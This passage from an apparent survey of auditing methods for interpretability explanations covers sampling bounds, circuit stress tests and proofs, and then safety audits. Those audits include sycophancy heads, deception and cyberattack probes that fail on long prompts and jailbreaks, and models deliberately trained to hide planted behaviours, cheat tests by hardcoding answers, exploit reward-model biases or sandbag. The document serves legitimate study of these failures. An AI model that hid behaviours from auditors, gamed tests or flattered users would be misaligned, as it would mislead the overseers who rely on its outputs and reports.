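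Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. If a feature has a clear explanation on Wikipedia and a poor one on computer code, it may do different things in the two, which is what an auditor hopes to discover. But van der Ben and colleagues found similar instability between the Pile and C4, which both contain a broad range of web text, so at least some of the variation is probably noise. They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting any difference. An auditor could do the same for each domain, and take a gap between two domains seriously only if it is clearly larger than the gap between two draws from one domain.

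The study covered about 250 features per experiment, in one layer of each model, and a single model did all the scoring, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings. But repeating a draw takes so little effort that there is little reason to skip it.

### Estimating which weights matter on each token

Effect-weighted coverage requires each component's effect on every input, and ablating components one at a time takes a lot of compute. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* may be a shortcut. It splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It simultaneously trains a second network to estimate how much each piece matters on each token, from 0 (the piece can be removed) to 1 (the piece must be kept).

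In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method found 9,972 pieces in regular use. An average of 205 of them, or about 2%, mattered on any one token. An auditor could gather all the tokens on which a piece matters and test its explanation there. This would be better than choosing tokens by activation, because a piece can respond strongly to an input but other pieces can later cancel its effect.

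The training also accounts for pieces that cancel each other out, which ordinary ablation can miss. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts, removing both changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. The method therefore requires that the output stay the same when any combination of the pieces rated unimportant on a token is removed, wholly or partly. During training, an optimiser searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

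This requirement is also meant to allow explanations from different domains to be combined. Suppose one set of pieces accounts for the model's behaviour on code and another for its behaviour on prose. If the ratings are right, a model containing both sets should still behave correctly on both, because the additional pieces don't interfere. Without the requirement, a method could reproduce every output by inventing a separate piece for each training example, but that would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the model works.

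The current ratings fall well short of this ideal. When the researchers scaled each piece by its estimated importance, the model predicted text only as well as the original did about 9% of the way through its training. They also used the optimiser to search for damaging combinations of the pieces rated unimportant. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of those pieces matter a great deal in some combinations. The researchers don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they can't yet say how much is enough for explanations to add up.

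A smaller unit doesn't necessarily do only one job, either. The researchers saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated things, depending on whether the input pointed along the piece's reading direction or against it.

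## Estimating what happens on inputs the auditor has not seen

Every score so far describes inputs already run through the model. An auditor also needs to know how often an explanation will fail on new inputs. The auditor can use statistics to bound that rate if the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. For inputs from elsewhere, the auditor has to search for failures or prove that there are none.

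### Random sampling and the rule of three

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random, and the explanation is right about every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this "rule of three", an auditor who finds no failures in n random inputs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.3%.

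*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes circuits selected for choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. In each of two rounds, the selected circuit got all 256 fresh prompts right. In a third round, with more development data and 512 fresh prompts, the selected circuit missed one. Testing 256 prompts without an error rules out only failure rates above about 1.2%, so one later miss in 512, a rate of about 0.2%, is not surprising.

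The rule limits the average failure rate over all inputs, so a small domain could still have a high failure rate. A domain that makes up one input in 10,000 is absent from a random sample of 1,000 about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The auditor would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example from it. With K equally common domains, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the chance that n draws miss a particular one as about e^(−n/K). If a component had 1,000 equally common domains, a sample of 1,000 activations would miss about 37% of them.

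The rule also counts every failure equally. Suppose the explanation fails on 0.3% of inputs, the rule's upper limit when a sample of 1,000 contains no failures, and the component matters 100 times as much on those inputs as on the rest. Those failures would account for 23% of the component's total effect. An auditor who cares about effect-weighted coverage should draw inputs with probability proportional to the component's effect. The same rule then gives an upper limit on the effect-weighted failure rate, but this sampling requires an estimate of the effect on every input in the pool.

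### Sampling each domain separately

If the auditor already has a list of domains, it makes sense to sample each one separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. By the rule of three, 300 clean inputs from a domain put an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, however rare the domain is. For the domain that makes up one input in 10,000, collecting 300 examples by sampling randomly across all inputs would take about 3 million draws.

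An auditor who wants to bound the failure rates of several domains at once needs a larger sample from each. If 20 domains all had failure rates just above 1% and the auditor tested 300 inputs from each, there would be a 64% chance that at least one domain showed no failures. To be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below 1%, the auditor needs about 600 inputs per domain with no failures.

Software testers call this approach partition testing. In *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) compared it with random testing by the chance of finding at least one failure, and found that partition testing can do better, worse or equally well. To see why, suppose code makes up 10% of inputs and prose 90%, the explanation fails on 1% of all inputs, and the auditor can run 100 tests.

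| How the auditor spends 100 tests | Chance of finding a failure if all failures are in code | Chance if all failures are in prose |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63% | 63% |
| 50 on code, 50 on prose | 99% | 43% |
| 10 on code, 90 on prose | 65% | 63% |

Dividing tests in proportion to the size of each domain never does worse than random testing, but it does only slightly better. Dividing them equally makes sense if the small domains contain more than their share of the failures, which seems likely when researchers developed the explanation on common text.

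Stratified sampling helps only if the failures follow the boundaries the auditor has drawn. Dividing text into history, sport and news, for example, would do little to reveal the line-width head's cutoff at 1986. Clustering examples by what happens inside the model can suggest better boundaries. However the auditor divides the inputs, stratified sampling provides no information about inputs outside the listed domains.

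### Behaviours seen only once

An auditor can use a sample to estimate the unseen mass, which is the share of all activations that belong to behaviours absent from the sample. The auditor sorts the sampled activations by behaviour, then divides the number of behaviours that occur exactly once by the number of activations. If 12 behaviours each occur once in 10,000 activations, about 0.12% of all activations belong to behaviours the auditor has not seen. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

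To see why it works, take a behaviour with probability p. The chance that n draws miss it and the next draw hits it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the expected unseen mass. The chance that the behaviour occurs exactly once in n draws is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. *Forking* (2026) notes that the count from n draws strictly estimates the unseen mass after n − 1 draws, but this makes little difference in a large sample.

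The estimate is much less precise than "0.12%" suggests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution: with probability 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent draws differs from the true unseen mass by at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the guaranteed bound on the error is about 5 percentage points, about forty times the estimate. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee must hold for the worst possible distribution. But an auditor would need about 26 million draws to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

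You can't tell from the unseen mass how many behaviours are missing, either. The 0.12% could be one behaviour or a hundred. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies these methods to language model outputs, also uses Chao's estimator. In its simplest form, the estimator puts the number of unseen types at f₁²/(2f₂) or more, where f₁ is the number of types seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. With 12 behaviours seen once and 4 seen twice, at least about 18 would remain unseen.

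### What the estimate assumes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that draws are independent, but activations from the same document are not. If a single Hebrew document produces 50 activations of some behaviour, that behaviour is left out of the count of types seen once, even though only one document contained it. The estimate of the unseen mass is then too low. Taking one activation per document avoids this. The samples in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* also come in groups, and its curves of new discoveries average over 150 random orderings. Reordering smooths the curves, but it can't change how many types occur once in the full sample.

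The auditor also needs a fixed rule for telling behaviours apart. If every activation counts as its own behaviour, the estimate is 100%, and if all activations count as one behaviour, it is zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* groups outputs by wording, which counts paraphrases as separate types and biases the estimate upward. An auditor who sorts examples by eye is more likely to underestimate, by filing an unfamiliar behaviour under a familiar label. For example, an auditor who described the line-width head as "joining what the tokenizer has split" would count split words and split years as one behaviour.

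The most important assumption is that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the sample. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the unseen mass can grow by at most a factor of k, and so can the rule-of-three limit. When the hospital in the earlier example adopted the model, medical text became ten times as common, so an unseen mass of 0.12% could have grown to 1.2%. People who write jailbreaks choose inputs that ordinary text almost never contains, so k has no useful upper limit for those inputs, and a random sample of ordinary text offers almost no protection against them.

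Software testers use the estimate to decide when they have tested enough. *STADS* (2018) compares a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, to an ecologist who collects species. If the first error would count as a new species, the next input is no more likely to expose an error than to reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the probability of discovering a new species to assess the risk that remains after a series of tests without errors.

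The argument is weaker for an explanation, which can also fail on a behaviour the auditor has already seen. Five examples of a behaviour without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to this problem for deployed machine-learning systems. It sets a minimum amount of data for each state a system may encounter, and estimates how much of the system's use falls in states below that minimum. An auditor who wanted to limit each behaviour's failure rate to 1% could set the minimum at 300 examples.

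### Counting activated neurons

Sorting behaviours takes a lot of work, so some researchers have looked for a measure of thoroughness that a computer can calculate automatically. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapts code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes, to neural networks. Its neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a threshold.

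Neuron coverage can miss domains if neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that responds to three unrelated features counts as covered after one strong activation, even if the tests never include the other two features. Coverage is also a poor guide to test quality. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that these tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular predictions. High neuron coverage is therefore not good evidence that the tests have reached every domain.

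### Searching for the worst cases

An auditor can look for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. The first, a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, chooses which person a sentence should name last. The second, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter the documentation of a Python function should describe next.

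For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and ran all 1 million combinations. In each run, the parts of the model outside the circuit took their values from the replacement prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's prediction and the full model's. For example, the divergence is 5 if the full model is certain of a word to which the circuit gives a probability of 0.7%.

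| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The average error of the circuit for choosing the person is nearly as large as the worst error of the circuit for years. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso read the ten worst cases for choosing the person and found that many involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Few auditors would have listed romantic gifts as a domain, so a search can help find domains that a list would miss.

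In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt. It contained a parameter called "file", which the circuit tended to predict even though the original prompt didn't mention it. In the years task, the worst cases paired a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers can follow, with a replacement year of 01, which nearly all can follow. The circuit's top prediction still matched the model's in every one of these pairs.

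These results probably make the circuits look somewhat worse than earlier tests would have, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts more freely than the original dataset did. A replacement prompt could bring in a different object or place, which may explain some of the divergence. But the search covered only eight objects in the dataset for choosing the person, and the circuit might do even worse on others. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour.

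uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples it takes to put a limit on bad cases. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A limit on the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236. Their own million combinations reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so they conservatively treat them as 1,000 independent samples. No number of random samples can limit the true maximum in this way, because the worst input may be one that nobody drew.

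### Failures that tests may never reach

Some failures are so narrow that testers are unlikely to find them. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves that a slightly enlarged transformer can have such failures. Take a transformer that computes some function of a string of bits, and pick t of those bits, which can form 2ᵗ patterns. For each pattern, one more attention head and six more numbers in the residual stream are enough to build an altered transformer that computes the same function except on some inputs containing that pattern.

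Every test input contains exactly one of the patterns, so a test can rule out at most one altered transformer. Ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ tests, more than a billion for t = 30. The additional head makes no difference to the answer on any input without the pattern, so an auditor who ablated it there would record it as idle, like the second head in the four-string model.

This is a worst case, and training might rarely produce such transformers. To find out, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 450 small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. The models had passed extensive checks, but 55 made errors on held-out sums. Ten of the 150 models for ten-bit numbers were faulty. They typically made about five errors each among some 3.1 million test cases, and no two shared an error. Ten well-chosen tests would have exposed all ten, while random testing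 would have needed 3,010,601 tests, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

A few errors in 3 million cases hardly affect average coverage, but they matter if a single failure would be unacceptable or if somebody is looking for inputs that cause one. The theorem also applies only to auditors who can see just the inputs and outputs, and an auditor who can inspect the weights has more evidence.

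### Estimating the chance of a rare output

An auditor may want to know the probability of an output that is too rare to appear in any reasonable sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate this in transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew sequences of random tokens from eight simple distributions and chose target tokens that the model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running the model about 4.3 billion times per distribution, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

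One approach is importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the rare output and then reweights them, much as the crowd-sourcing study of neuron explanations did with images. Suppose an output occurs on one input in a million, and oversampling makes the inputs that cause it 10,000 times as common. A sample of 1,000 should contain about ten of them. Each gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. The method has to find inputs that cause the output, so it can fail where a search would.

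The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's activations, which doesn't require any examples of the rare output. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits each activation from an ordinary sample into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts are not independent.

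Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate. However, its estimates for the rarest outputs were often zero. Wu and Hilton also corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an auditor wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used a score that needs no such correction. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, recombination was the strongest of the older methods.

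Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare output in steps. For example, nine steps with a chance of one in ten each give a combined chance of one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the output, then copies and slightly changes the rest. On the same score, it beat recombination in two of the three models and roughly tied in the third. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. For a safety audit, a method that overestimates is probably the better choice. If a method estimates zero when the true probability is one in a million, an auditor could approve a model that will fail many times once it has millions of users.

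These methods could help when a model's use changes. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic output under it. Their definition of a catastrophic output covers any property of the output that a program can check. An auditor could extend this approach to estimate the chance that an explanation of a component is wrong on an input where the component has a large effect.

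The experiments are still far from that, since they concern single tokens in tiny models, with input tokens drawn independently. Parulekar and Liu describe a step towards realistic outputs by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate the chance that a given prompt leads to a harmful response. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model steered towards unsafe behaviour, and reweight the results.

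### Proofs over every input in a defined set

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds on every input in a defined set. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that this requires an exact mathematical statement of the property, which is extremely hard to write for something like "recognises dogs". An explanation that precisely predicts a component's behaviour is already such a statement, but the size of the networks is a harder problem.

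*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns an explanation of how the models work into proofs about 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The models read four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. According to the explanation, the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one less than it.

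The simplest proof doesn't use the explanation and runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and don't check all of the simpler sequences.

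| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation (best version) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The third loses much more because it in effect replaces everything the explanation leaves out with the values that would lower accuracy the most. The proved accuracy therefore also measures how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing how accurate and simple an explanation is.

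A proof of average accuracy can leave a domain uncovered. A model guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, and these could all be of one kind. If an auditor needs only the average, testing a few thousand random inputs would show with high confidence that these models are more than 99% accurate. The proof is worth the effort if the auditor needs certainty or wants to test how much the explanation accounts for.

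Assuming worst-case errors becomes a serious problem as calculations get longer. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could simplify the final product with little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that the errors in many networks cancel out for no reason that a short explanation could capture.

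*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a way to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's output, with everything outside the circuit fixed at zero. The proof covers every image that differs by at most a small amount from one in a chosen set. The method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then uses an existing verification program to bound how far the two outputs can differ.

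They compared these circuits with circuits that had passed the same tolerance test only on sampled images.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
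| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found by proof hold throughout the neighbourhood and are only slightly larger on average. Hadad and colleagues got similar results when they varied the values that replace the rest of the network. Circuits that worked with zeros or averages often failed with other values the network could produce.

Each guarantee covers infinitely many images, but all of them closely resemble images the researchers chose. The proof doesn't rule out a component doing something else on a new kind of image. Text is harder still, because replacing one token can change the meaning completely, so there is no obvious equivalent of a slightly altered image. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this line of work and the one that Gross and colleagues began still use small models, because the techniques are hard to scale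 to modern transformers.

*BlockCert* (2025) works with a larger language model, TinyLlama, but offers a weaker guarantee. It replaces each block of the model with a structured substitute and issues a certificate that records the substitute's error and coverage. A computer-checked theorem combines the block errors into a limit on the whole model's error. The theorem is sound, but the limit depends on assumptions about how quickly each block's output can change as its input changes, and on errors measured on particular inputs. The certificate can therefore miss errors on kinds of input that the sample left out.

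Somani obtained a full proof at the scale of GPT-2 small by changing the model until it was simple enough to verify. Earlier attempts had shown why this was necessary. In those attempts, the task was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket, which is much like closing quotes. The first circuit got 247 of 256 new prompts right, and the second got 255 of 256. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads.

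For the quotation-mark task, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by their identity and position. The resulting circuit has three connections. A solver proved in about 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark on each of 1,280 listed prompts, and that it still does so if its final activations change slightly. Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the choices themselves.

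The proof doesn't show that the original model works this way. Before adding any programs to the model, Somani ablated the two heads of an earlier version of the circuit. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it must have another way to reach the answer. The solver also found a short artificial input, outside the list of prompts, on which the verified property fails.

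## Evidence from safety audits

Suppose an auditor finds an attention head that makes a chatbot agree with users' false claims about history, and ablating the head stops the behaviour on every test prompt. That result alone doesn't support reporting that the developer can fix the problem by removing the head.

### From one component to the whole model

The auditor also needs three premises:

- The tested inputs include every domain where the behaviour would matter.
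- The head does nothing else of consequence.
- No other component does the same job on other inputs.

Earlier findings give reasons to doubt all three. A circuit found on questions about the first object in a list did badly on questions about the eighth, and history and medicine differ more than those two kinds of question do. Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have at least two roles, and experts often have many. Somani's model usually chose the right quotation mark even without the two heads in its circuit.

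The most important premise depends on how the finding is used. If the developer removes the head, the model also loses any other functions the head had. If the developer uses the head as an alarm, its other functions cause false alarms, and parallel components cause missed cases. If the auditor clears a head because its known function is harmless, that decision relies on the head having no second function.

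An auditor who is 80% confident in each of the three premises should be only about 51% confident in all three if they are independent, which they probably aren't. Testing more domains also gives the auditor more chances to notice a second job or a parallel component, so it is usually the best use of extra effort.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers usually measure it as a single rate of agreement. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether sycophancy is a single thing inside Google's open chat model Gemma-2-9B-it. They assembled 948 situations in which a user puts social pressure on the model, and ran each with a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and with three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one that agrees to win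 approval and one that agrees to avoid conflict.

The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model that sorted them into five classes was right 57.8% of the time and recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding replies, about the rate expected from guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

That classifier might only have been detecting which persona was in the system prompt, so Jain and colleagues removed the personas and used the situation alone to elicit each kind of agreement. A new classifier still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Classifiers trained on one set-up did poorly on the other at first, but accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers subtracted a constant difference between the set-ups.

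They then ablated 96 heads one at a time. Of these, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two kinds. No head was selective for approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding agreement, which relied mostly on a hub of heads that all three kinds share. An auditor who tested only warm agreement would therefore find specialised heads and might report having located sycophancy in the model. Removing those heads would do little about any of the three kinds. Even for warm agreement, ablating the most important of its heads together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

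The heads in the shared hub contribute to at least three kinds of agreement and may well have other functions, so an auditor would need to study them on ordinary text before recommending their removal.

Another experiment counts directly against the premise that no parallel route exists. For each kind of agreement, the researchers found eight directions in the residual stream that capture most of its difference from the neutral runs. Adding them to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. But removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed the model's output by less than 7%, so the model can produce the behaviour without them.

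Behavioural and internal audits could lead to different conclusions about which kind of sycophancy to fix. With the neutral prompt, the model's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding kind 84.7% of the time, but its text was closest to the approval-seeking kind 54.2% of the time.

The study covers one model, and only six of its 42 layers, so 576 heads remain untested. Jain and colleagues chose the three kinds themselves, based on a theory of human personality, and accept that others may exist. They add that the separation inside the model may reflect patterns in how the situations are worded.

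### Detectors on new kinds of input

Many safety teams train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and raises an alarm, instead of trying to explain a component fully. Researchers can easily check the premise about tested domains with a probe, because they can train it on some kinds of input and score it on others.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Google DeepMind. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. This can happen when a probe scores every token and averages the scores, which is a common design. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. A 100-token prompt then averages +0.2, which triggers the alarm, but a 10,000-token prompt containing the same harmful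 passage averages −0.99 and does not trigger it.

One of the new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. It did better on long prompts. The researchers estimate that training on long prompts instead would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

Kramár and colleagues give an unusually clear list of the nine kinds of input they used, including short attacks, attacks spread over several turns and harmless requests that resemble attacks. They used five kinds for training, two for setting the alarm threshold and all nine in the final test. The four kinds that appeared only in the test were ordinary long prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by an automated search. Readers can therefore tell which results measure transfer to a new kind of input.

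The new designs largely handled long inputs, but broad accuracy also required diverse training data, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained only partly solved. A combined system, in which a language model judged the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain, made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

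Deception detectors vary even more in performance between domains. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of honest and deceptive answers. On new examples of the same kind, three had a perfect AUC of 1.000. On two other datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722, but this figure describes neither dataset well, since the best score was 0.992 on one and 0.706 on the other.

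In both the training data and the easier dataset, the honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers, and only the system prompt made an answer deceptive. A probe could therefore succeed on the easier dataset by detecting an instruction to deceive. In the harder dataset, the deception was in the answer itself. The problem may shrink in larger models, since another team's probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the harder dataset.

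*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, with an AUC of 1.000 every time. However, the answers shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. If a detector depends on format, changing the topic doesn't test it on a new domain. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Kumar found that a change of style alone reduced probes on models with 27 billion parameters to chance performance.

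There seems to be some general signal of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 types of deception. For eight types, the matching probe was among the three best, compared with about three types expected by chance. Many probes, including ones built for other types, detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and warns that even broadly trained detectors may miss new types of deception.

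A detector may fail on a new domain because it relies on the wrong directions in the model's activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They broke the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and had a language model judge from examples which components reflected deception in general. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the original probe and one trained on the new domain could be closed by limiting probes to those components. These probes closed 78% of the gap on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The method is promising, but because its results differed so much between the two domains, an auditor still has to test each new one.

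### Planted behaviours

With an ordinary model, nobody knows what an audit has missed. Some researchers therefore train models to misbehave in a known way and check whether an auditor can identify the behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, producing 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts to audit each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

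| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automated continuation of raw text | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prompts that supply the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Audits seem to miss behaviours more often when they are limited to a narrow context. With chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies. Hostility to AI regulation appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation, and the agent found it in one of 16 attempts on the models that were easiest to audit. The agent also rarely found that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

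The behaviours also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents that read direct descriptions of this still mistook it for sycophancy. Another cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Its SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked it general questions about code and missed the cheating. A better test would plant the same behaviour in domains of several sizes and compare how often auditors find it.

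The design of the internal tools may explain some of the misses. Three of them, including the SAEs, used activations from just 50 general-purpose prompts. If none of these prompts came from someone claiming to work at Anthropic, the components behind the favouritism may have been inactive on all 50. None of the internal tools helped to find this behaviour. The tool that helped makes the model write the user's next message. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used these to identify the domain to test. With this tool, successes rose to 15 out of 16 attempts on one model and 14 out of 16 on another.

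A narrow behaviour can leave traces on general prompts. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features raised the detection of hostility to regulation from 1 of 16 attempts to 8 of 16. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14 of 16.

A ready-made list of domains can also make an audit worse. The standard scenarios in the table are the defaults from Petri, an auditing tool, and mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, because this behaviour is easiest to see over several turns. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts, down from 60. Agents that read the transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them.

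The agent's success depended heavily on how the developer had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that found problems in one model would find them in another.

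### One cause behind many narrow behaviours

A second planted-behaviour audit used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which favours descriptions that capture the activation's content.

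The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented study. The study listed 52 biases that reward models (the models that score answers during training) supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the odd behaviours all came from the target exploiting flaws it knew reward models to have.

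Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the target's training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this, and SAEs didn't reliably help. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found.

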